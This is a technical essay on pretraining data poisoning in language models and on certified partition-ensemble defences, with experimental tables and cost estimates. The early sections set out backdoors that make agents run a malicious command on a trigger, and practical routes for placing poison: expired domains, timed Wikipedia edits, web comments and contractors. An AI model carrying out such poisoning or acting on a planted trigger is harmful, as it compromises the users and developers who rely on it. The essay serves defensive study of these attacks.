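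Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. With poison making up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, this trigger succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The other trigger, a rare string of characters hidden in text that the agent reads, succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of requests for the same three models. Across individual attempts, the largest model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string.

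A share of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents, since Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of the same corpus with 2,500. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The 500,000 documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so they contained about 240 times as many tokens.

They also tried smaller numbers, mostly training each model on a corpus suited to its size. The table shows the success rates after all later training, again with 32 attempts per request.

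| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% |
| 250 | Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% |
| 250 | File path | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% |
| 250 | File path | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% |
| 250 | File path | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0% |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.1% |
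| 2,500 | Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | File path | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% |
| 2,500 | File path | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% |

The 250-document attack failed every time. Because the documents are short, the fairest comparison with the gibberish backdoor is the 2,500-document attacks, which used about 500,000 poisoned tokens. In the gibberish experiment, 420,000 tokens reliably produced the backdoor. Here a slightly larger amount had almost no effect, so either the behaviour is harder to teach or later training removed most of it. It is hard to tell which from these experiments, because a model fresh from pretraining cannot yet act as an agent.

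Whether 2,500 poisoned documents were enough for the largest model depends on the success rate the attacker needs. The agent ran the command in only 0.07% of single attempts, and on 1.4% of requests when it had 32 tries at each. It never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. This backdoor would be useless against one chosen victim, but perhaps useful against a product with millions of users. A threshold for the number of documents therefore means little without a stated success rate.

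Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Their runs at 0.1% support this well, because the three models differed only in size and were trained on the same amounts of clean text and poison. The low-count runs are much less consistent. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of requests for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and on 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on two and a half times as much clean text, which may have diluted the poison. The difference may also be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single training run and results can vary widely between runs. At 0.1%, three runs of the largest model with the rare string gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. The near-constant threshold may hold for this kind of backdoor too, but these runs cannot confirm it.

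How the documents were written made a larger difference than the size of the model. At the same 0.1%, on the largest model with the file-path trigger, one style of poisoned document reached 92.7% and another only 3.2%. A published threshold is therefore an upper limit on what a skilled attacker needs, and better attacks can lower it. An operator who sets the budget at today's threshold for running commands assumes that nobody will improve on the first attempts.

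### When the percentage does matter

Some attackers may simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that it approximately follows the formula

damage ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Here the percentage counts. If the corpus doubles, an attacker has to place twice as much poison to keep ε the same.

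A model trained on clean data sits near a minimum of its error. If a little poison shifts the model by an amount proportional to ε, the error rises only in proportion to ε², so the exponent a should be 2. The measured exponents, however, were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show that fractional exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and training limits their influence. In a simplified regression problem, they derive an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the data grows in step with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful, where a smaller q means more extreme examples. For q = 2 these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

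The researchers did not measure whether any backdoor worked, so their formula cannot be used to set a poisoning budget. But it is consistent with the finding that backdoors can go unnoticed, because general damage falls as the poisoned share of the data falls, while a backdoor needs only enough examples to teach the model one association. The poisoned Pythia model that Souly and colleagues tested scored almost the same as the original on standard benchmarks.

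### How much poison an attacker could place

The best-known estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker could place comes from image datasets. Some of these datasets are so large that their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. The owner of an address can change what it shows after the list is published, and some of the domains on these lists have expired and are for sale. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) counted the images on domains that anyone could have bought in August 2022.

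For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 70,000 images). For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied. In LAION-400M, 0.02% would be 80,000 images.

These figures do not apply directly to language models, because the datasets pair images with captions and the attacker would have controlled only the images. Defences have also improved, since six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which detect changed files. The price does still apply, and for $60 an attacker could have placed 160 times as many items as the gibberish backdoor needed documents.

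Wikipedia is closer to the text that language models learn from. Its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many datasets use periodic copies of the whole site. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it is copied, and the copy would keep the edit after volunteers restored the page. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini group's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be roughly 450,000 articles of average length, out of about seven million in English Wikipedia.

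Souly and colleagues convert the 6.5% of Wikipedia into 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, which would make Wikipedia about 4% of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. The first figure is a share of tokens and the second a share of documents, and the versions differ, but a roughly sixtyfold gap is too large to ignore. The number of articles is the safer basis for a certificate, which needs a number of documents anyway.

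Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would reach the final training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced real comments with test comments in saved copies of these pages and ran the copies through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The test comments survived text extraction on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the later filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so a comment could reach the training data through about one page in 750.

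At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Since 3.4% of pages have comment sections, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

This may be too low for the attacks described above. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. To place the same 420,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which means posting more than 200,000. Nobody has tested whether 250 pages with one short comment each would be enough. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite their training data. Graf and colleagues also found that such rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false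 claims about companies.

The 0.13% could also be too high. A page's comment section may not be open to everyone, and moderators or spam filters would remove some comments. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, for ethical reasons, and tested only one developer's filters. Other ways of adding text to strangers' pages may fail completely. For instance, automated advertisements do not appear in the plain text that crawlers collect.

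The number of suitable pages doesn't usefully limit how many poisoned documents an attacker could place. Commenting on every suitable page in the sample of 181,857 would have produced about 240 poisoned documents, and doing the same across a billion crawled pages would produce about 1.3 million. The limit is how many comments an attacker can post before website owners or developers notice, which no study has measured. For pretraining, a budget of 250 poisoned documents is therefore a lower bound, taken from the easiest known backdoor, and tens of thousands is a reasonable guess at what a determined attacker could place. Certifying against 40,000 would take more than 80,000 voters even if they all agreed.

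Buying a domain, editing Wikipedia and posting a comment all alter an item already in the dataset, so each counts as two changes unless the operator assigns pages to shards by web address.

Unlike with web text, an operator often knows who supplied its fine-tuning data and can limit how much each person contributes. Souly and colleagues note that this data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this risk less than poisoning through the web. If no contractor may supply more than 200 examples, one dishonest contractor can poison at most 200, and two working together at most 400. These limits hold only if the operator can tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

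## Does splitting the data more finely always certify more?

Training more voters raises the limit of about S/2 on the certified radius, but it leaves each voter with less data. The voters then make more mistakes and agree less often, so the vote margin shrinks. The radius is about μS/2, where μ is the margin as a share of the votes, so a finer split raises the radius only while μ shrinks by a smaller factor than S grows, and lowers it beyond that point.

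### From handwritten digits to photographs

Levine and Feizi measured both effects in 2020 on three image datasets: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of 43 types of German traffic signs). The median radius in the table is the largest number of added or removed training images for which at least half of the test images are both classified correctly and certified.

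| Dataset | Voters | Images per shard | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius | Limit (S/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |
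| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

On MNIST, using 2.5 times as many voters cut the median image's margin from about 75% of the votes to 34%. The margin fell by a factor of only 2.2, so the radius rose by 14%. On CIFAR-10, using five times as many voters cut the margin from about 36% to 4%, and the radius fell from nine to five. With 1,000 voters, the ensemble mislabelled more than half of the test images even without poison, so no median radius exists. For traffic signs, doubling the number of voters cut the margin from 80% to 8%. The best number of voters for the signs is probably between 40 and 100, since fewer than 40 cannot certify 20 changes.

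These declines apply to the median image. Some images remain easy for voters trained on very little data, and a larger ensemble certifies those images against more poisoning. An operator who needs certificates only for easy decisions can therefore split the data more finely than one who needs them for most decisions.

The datasets differ so much mainly because voters need more examples to learn some tasks than others. A voter trained on a shard of 50 images, about five per class, reached 77% accuracy on MNIST but only 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. MNIST digits are simple shapes on a plain background, whereas two CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs can differ in pose, colour, lighting and surroundings.

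Voters also share more of their mistakes on some datasets than on others. If voters made mistakes independently and each was right more than half the time, a large ensemble would be right nearly every time. The 50 voters on CIFAR-10 were right 56% of the time, but their ensemble reached only 70%, so most of them must have misclassified some of the same photographs. On MNIST, voters that were right slightly less than half the time formed an ensemble with 93% accuracy, because their wrong votes were scattered over many digits.

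With 50 voters, the radius could be at most 25 for both traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but the signs came much closer to that limit. With 100 voters, each shard had only about nine images per type of sign, and the voters' accuracy halved. Levine and Feizi suggest that many shards then had no examples of some signs in certain lighting. Evening out the brightness of all the images beforehand improved results substantially for 100 voters and less for 50, where the median radius rose from 20 to 23.

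### Voters that start with some knowledge

How much data a voter needs also depends on its earlier training. In their experiments on attacks that change only labels, Levine and Feizi could train one network on all the images, without their labels, to learn useful visual features. Every voter built on this network and had to learn only the labels in its own shard.

| Dataset | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median number of changed labels certified |
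|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 200 | 91.5% | 96.3% | 99 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

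On CIFAR-10, a voter trained on 50 labelled images now reached 76% accuracy instead of 23%, and the radius was still rising at 1,000 voters. But the guarantee is narrower, because a poisoned image could affect the shared network and, through it, every voter.

A larger radius can also come from voters that make the same mistakes. When Levine and Feizi gave all 3,000 voters on MNIST the same random seed instead of different ones, the median number of label changes the ensemble was certified to withstand rose from 645 to 663, but its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.6%.

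If a certificate takes account of how each voter learns, splitting the data at all can reduce how much is certified. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used certificates of this kind, which cover only changed labels. On MNIST, they certified 356 changed labels with 12 voters and only 82 with 1,200 at one strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. More voters helped when regularisation was weak but hurt beyond a certain strength. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

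### How many voters a dataset can support

Wang and Feizi studied a much harder task in 2023, using 1,281,167 ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They varied the difficulty by changing how many guesses the classifier got. Top-1 accuracy counts only its first choice, while top-100 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among its first 100.

| Voters | Images per shard | Top-1 accuracy | Top-100 accuracy | Total training time |
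|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours |
| 3 | 427,000 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 320,000 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 183,000 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours |
| 9 | 142,000 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours |
| 16 | 80,000 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours |

An ensemble of sixteen voters can certify at most eight changes, and even this small ensemble lost almost two-thirds of the single model's top-1 accuracy. On the easier top-100 task, accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points. Each voter trained on 80,000 images, 4,000 times as many as each voter in the largest MNIST ensemble.

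The training times fell because Wang and Feizi made the voters smaller as their number grew, dividing the width of each network layer by the square root of the number of voters, S. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so S narrow networks need roughly as much computation per image as one wide network. Each voter also trains on only its own shard.

Using narrower networks accounts for little of the lost accuracy. A single network of half the original width reached 50.7% when trained on all the images, while four voters of that width, each trained on a quarter of the images, together reached only 32.1%.

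Wang and Feizi propose estimating how many voters a dataset can support with the data-to-complexity ratio, which is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a single model needs to come close to the desired accuracy. An operator can find that second number by training single models on small fractions of the data, without building an ensemble. One of the 16 voters took only 0.2 hours to train.

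Suppose the operator wants at least 80% top-100 accuracy. A single voter trained on a seventh of the images reached 81.2%, and one trained on a ninth reached 77.3%, so the rule gives about seven voters. This is cautious, since voting improves accuracy and the ensemble of 16 also met the target. However, the rule is meant to preserve accuracy rather than maximize the radius. On MNIST, the larger radius came from the ensemble whose voters were right only half the time.

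### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues ties the limit for every defence to the number of examples needed for learning, where learning means giving the best answer with a fixed probability, such as 90%. Under this conjecture, if an input takes at least n clean examples to learn, an attacker can reduce any method trained on N examples to guessing on that input by making N/n changes to the training data, up to a constant factor. The conjecture excludes methods that ignore their data, because one that always gave the same answer would be immune to poisoning and might be right by luck.

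If one example in every n is poisoned, a random selection of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average. Intuitively, this makes it hard for a learner that needs n clean examples to find a large enough clean set.

Wang and colleagues make this more precise by comparing two possible sources of data, such as two versions of the world in which the input has different correct answers. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Two theorems hold:

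- To tell the sources apart with a given confidence, a learner needs at least a number of examples of the order of 1/δ.
- An attacker can make N examples from one source look exactly like N examples from the other by changing about δN of them.

If n is of the order of 1/δ, the attacker needs about N/n changes, as conjectured. This is true when a learner has to memorise K unrelated answers, and also when it can already sort inputs into K groups and only has to learn each group's label. In the second case, learning one group's label takes a number of examples proportional to K. An attacker can swap two groups' labels by altering about 2N/K examples, and no learner can then tell which labelling is genuine.

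But the first theorem gives only a minimum for n, and the true number can be much larger. Suppose the task is to say which side of a coin comes up more often, and the coin lands heads 51% of the time. Telling this coin from one that lands heads 49% of the time takes about 4,100 tosses for a 90% chance of being right, while the theorem's minimum is only about 40. With a million recorded tosses, N/n is about 240, but an attacker would have to add about 20,000 false tails to make tails the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant factor can make the formula fit all cases.

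Counting tosses is the same as running a partition ensemble with one toss per shard, which certifies against about 10,000 changes. The finest possible split is best here, even though each voter is barely better than a guess.

The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for tasks with noisy answers. The same gap affects the third problem that Wang and colleagues analyse, in which each class's examples follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their result gives only a minimum for n, which may be far too low when an input is almost equally close to two classes. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the memorising and label-matching problems as rigorously proved.

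Results about the worst possible data do support the conjectured scaling. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training set. It proves that when one of the candidate rules fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is. Without poison, n examples allow an error on the order of d/n. Poisoning one example in every n is therefore about as harmful as having only n clean examples.

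*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this to data that no rule fits perfectly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the unavoidable extra error is √(dη) with poison and √(d/n) with n clean examples, which again match when η = 1/n. A learner has to choose its answers partly at random to achieve this error. On the worst data, an attacker with a small budget can push the error of any deterministic learner, including a partition ensemble, close to 100%. Such data puts the learner near a tie, so a few changes decide the answer. The worst case is a poor guide to inputs for which the clean data clearly favours one answer.

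Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of their conjecture, that a defence which tolerates much more poison than a partition ensemble should contain a more data-efficient way to learn. Defences based on nearest neighbours, which label an image by looking up similar training images, tolerated more poison on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues then gave the partition ensemble's voters the same lookup method and let them abstain when no training image was similar enough. With these changes, the ensemble certified about as much as the nearest-neighbour defences.

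The limit applies to an attacker who can use the whole budget against one input. An attacker who wants to make a model worse on all inputs has to use the same poison against all of them, which is harder. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* illustrates the difference with CIFAR-10. An ensemble of 500 voters certifies none of the test images once an attacker may change 0.5% of the training set, yet the best known attacks on overall accuracy, with 3% poison, lower an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%.

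### What a larger corpus buys

With shards of a fixed size m, the certified radius grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, and certifying against r changes requires at least (2r + 1)m/μ documents. With 100,000 documents per shard and μ = 0.5, certifying against 250 added documents would require a corpus of about 100 million documents. A corpus of a billion would allow certification against about 2,500 added documents.

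In an ensemble, 250 poisoned documents can affect at most 250 voters, and a larger corpus adds voters that those documents cannot affect. An ordinary model gains no comparable protection from a larger corpus, since 250 documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor at every size Souly and colleagues tried.

But developers usually collect more data to make a model better. If the shard size stays fixed, the extra data trains more voters, each no better than before, so the ensemble's accuracy falls further behind that of a single model trained on the whole corpus. If the developer enlarges the shards to keep up, the certified radius grows more slowly than the corpus, or not at all.

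### How many examples does a language model need?

For a language model, n depends heavily on the prompt. Almost any page of English helps a model learn where to put a verb, but perhaps one document in a million mentions the correct dose of a particular drug. A voter would then need about a million documents to have a good chance of learning the dose, so n is about a million. A corpus of a billion documents would contain about 1,000 mentions. N/n is also about 1,000, so the conjectured limit is on the order of the number of clean mentions. With a million documents in each shard, about 63% of the shards would contain at least one mention. If the voters trained on the other shards scattered their votes among many different doses, the ensemble could certify this answer against roughly 300 changes.

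It is also unclear what should count as success, because a classifier has one best label but a request for a summary has many good answers. A voter may need relatively few examples to write a good summary and far more to choose the same words as the other voters. The first number measures how hard the task is to learn, but the vote margin depends on the second. In many of these word choices, two continuations are almost equally likely, as with the nearly fair coin, and N/n is then a poor guide to how much poison a defence can tolerate.

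For a validity certificate, a useful definition of success would have to require that the model answers well and doesn't write a harmful phrase. If success only required avoiding the phrase, an untrained model would succeed because it writes random tokens, so n would be zero and N/n would be undefined.

Nobody knows the most data-efficient way to learn language either, so experiments with existing models can only give an upper bound on n. An operator can choose a shard size without knowing n by training a few dozen voters at each of several shard sizes, measuring their average vote margin on the prompts that need protection, and comparing the resulting values of μN/(2m). This extends Wang and Feizi's method from accuracy to agreement, and takes much less compute than training every ensemble in full.

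## What would it cost to certify 250 documents in pretraining?

The largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Under the radius formula, certifying a similar model against 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 voters, and 501 are enough only if they all agree. The developer can either divide the 260 billion tokens among the voters or find a separate 260 billion tokens for each.

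No one appears to have published a certified ensemble of language models pretrained on separate shards. Ghitu and Wicker partitioned only fine-tuning data. Any cost estimate therefore has to start from what researchers know about training single models.

### Rules for compute, model size and loss

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. If a model has P parameters and trains on T tokens, its training takes about

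C = 6PT

operations. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

A second rule links a model's size to the amount of text it should train on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the P and T that make the best use of a given amount of compute. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and had used about the same compute on 300 billion tokens.

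They measured quality by the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They described it with the formula

L = E + A / P^α + B / T^β

where E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training data.

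The constants in the 2022 paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of its plots and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other results. Their own fit agrees with the 20-to-1 rule:

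L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with three ways of counting parameters. The counts differed by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The best ratio also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute budget, the 2022 paper's estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 billion parameters on one dataset to 73 billion on another. But the lower figure came from the faulty formula, so the best size probably varies less between datasets than these estimates suggest.

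### Dividing one corpus among 501 voters

If the developer divides the 260 billion tokens among 501 voters, each shard has about 0.52 billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, that is enough for a model of about 26 million parameters. Each voter has 1/501 of the original model's parameters and trains on 1/501 of its text, so it takes 1/501² of the original compute. All 501 voters together take 1/501 of the original compute, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

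However, the loss roughly doubles. The table gives the predictions of the original formula with its unrounded constants, the 2024 re-fit, and another re-fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

| Version of the formula | Loss of one 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens | Loss of one 26-million-parameter voter on 0.52 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.07 | 4.29 |
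| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.10 | 4.44 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.13 | 4.60 |

A model with a loss of 2.1 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. With a loss of 4.4, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than 80. In the 2024 re-fit, the unavoidable loss is 1.82. The voter's small size adds 1.27 to that and its small shard adds 1.35, while the full model's size and data add about 0.15 and 0.14.

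The predictions for the voter are less reliable than their agreement suggests, because all three fits use the same training runs. The smallest models in those runs had somewhat more parameters than the voter, and the smallest training sets had about ten times as many tokens as the voter's.

A larger voter would also do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the aim is the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Here compute is plentiful and text is scarce, so it makes sense to use a larger voter and train it on its shard several times. The certificate still holds because the voter still depends on only one shard.

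*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how much rereading the same text helps models of 23 to 361 million parameters. For 0.5 billion distinct tokens, its results predict that loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters that reads the text 5.3 times. With that much repetition, a repeated token is worth on average about half as much as a new one. If repeated tokens count for half in the 2024 formula, the predicted loss is about 3.4, equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Training all 501 voters would then take about a sixteenth of the compute of the single 13-billion-parameter model.

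More compute would not lower the loss further. Past this point, making the model larger or repeating the text more often raised the predicted loss in the range that Chai and Xiong studied. They used only one training method, and others might get somewhat more out of the same text. But the limit is clearly the amount of text in each shard, and a voter with a loss of 3.4 is far worse than the model it is meant to replace.

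Keeping the voters at 13 billion parameters would be a poor use of compute. Training 501 of them on 0.52 billion tokens each would take as much compute as training the original model once, but each voter would have only 0.04 tokens per parameter. The 2024 formula predicts a loss of 3.3, which is probably too low. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their fit, because some of them had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute. Training such large voters on the same text repeatedly would not solve the problem either. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion.

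Voters that are unsure among dozens of tokens will also seldom all choose the same one, so in practice 501 would be too few.

### A full corpus for every voter

To keep every voter as good as the original model, the developer needs 501 separate corpora of 260 billion tokens each, or about 130 trillion distinct tokens. Training takes 501 times the original compute, about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A large developer could supply this much compute. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that used at least as much. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what the 501 voters would need. It estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times what the voters would need.

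Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, training the 501 voters would cost roughly ten million dollars, compared with perhaps $20,000 for one model. The voters don't exchange information during training, so the developer could train them one after another or in different data centres.

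But the same compute could train a much better single model, which the developer would give up to get the certificate. By the 20-to-1 rule, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.91, compared with 2.10 for each voter.

Text is harder to find than compute. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, almost exactly what the 501 voters need. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure of more than 100 trillion. But Villalobos and colleagues believe that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. That leaves at most 13 to 52 trillion tokens of Common Crawl.

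Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the part of the web that search engines index is larger, at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. If 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, the developer could collect 51 to 204 trillion. Reaching 130 trillion would mean gathering most of the usable text on the indexed web, much of which is missing from Common Crawl.

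Repeated reading helps much more here than it does with tiny shards. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from reading U distinct tokens R times, compared with reading the same number of new tokens, is about

0.0203 × [ (R − 1) P / U ]^1.07

bits per byte of text. If each 13-billion-parameter voter reads 65 billion distinct tokens four times, the formula gives 0.012 bits per byte. With about four bytes per token, that adds only 0.03 to a loss of 2.10. The ensemble then needs about 33 trillion distinct tokens instead of 130 trillion, which Common Crawl might just supply. The estimate relies on measurements from models at least 36 times smaller than these voters. Chai and Xiong also found that the order matters: a voter should go through its whole shard before starting again, because reading one portion several times in a row can raise the loss considerably.

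The developer can't save text by putting the same documents in several shards. If each document were in four shards, certifying against 250 insertions would take 2,001 unanimous voters. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of public text are available for training, but they count good text more than once to allow for repeated reading. Their estimate should therefore be compared with the 130 trillion tokens that the voters read in total, not with the number of distinct tokens.

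With four passes over each shard, 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens would support 200 to 800 voters of this quality. If all the voters agreed, they could certify against 99 to 399 inserted documents. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 24,600 such voters, far more than the available text could support.

These voters also fall short of what developers now expect from a small model. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger one of the same quality. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining. Giving each of 501 voters that much text of its own would take about 4,000 trillion tokens, more than the 3,100 trillion that Villalobos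 and colleagues estimate for the whole web, including private platforms and messages.

A developer might instead divide a corpus of 8 trillion tokens among the 501 voters. Each would get about 16 billion tokens, enough to train a model with 800 million parameters by the 20-to-1 rule, with a predicted loss of 2.59. Training the whole ensemble would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, only twice as much as the original 13-billion-parameter model. This design is probably the most realistic, but its voters are clearly weaker than that model.

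### Smaller margins and larger budgets

The table repeats both calculations for a vote margin of half the votes and for 40,000 inserted documents. The last two columns assume that each voter has 13 billion parameters and is trained on 260 billion distinct tokens, each seen once.

| Inserted documents | Margin (μ) | Voters | Tokens per voter if 260 billion are divided | Parameters per voter at 20 tokens each | Distinct tokens for full-quality voters | Compute for full-quality voters (FLOP) |
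|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 501 | 519 million | 26 million | 130 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 250 | 0.5 | 1,002 | 259 million | 13 million | 261 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 40,000 | 1 | 80,001 | 3.2 million | 160,000 | 20,800 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | 160,002 | 1.6 million | 81,000 | 41,600 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

Dividing the original corpus among 1,002 voters raises each voter's predicted loss to about 5.2. Training full-quality voters would together take about as much compute as training GPT-4, which is still affordable for a large developer. But even if each voter trained on its data four times, they would need 65 trillion distinct tokens in total, more than the usable part of Common Crawl contains.

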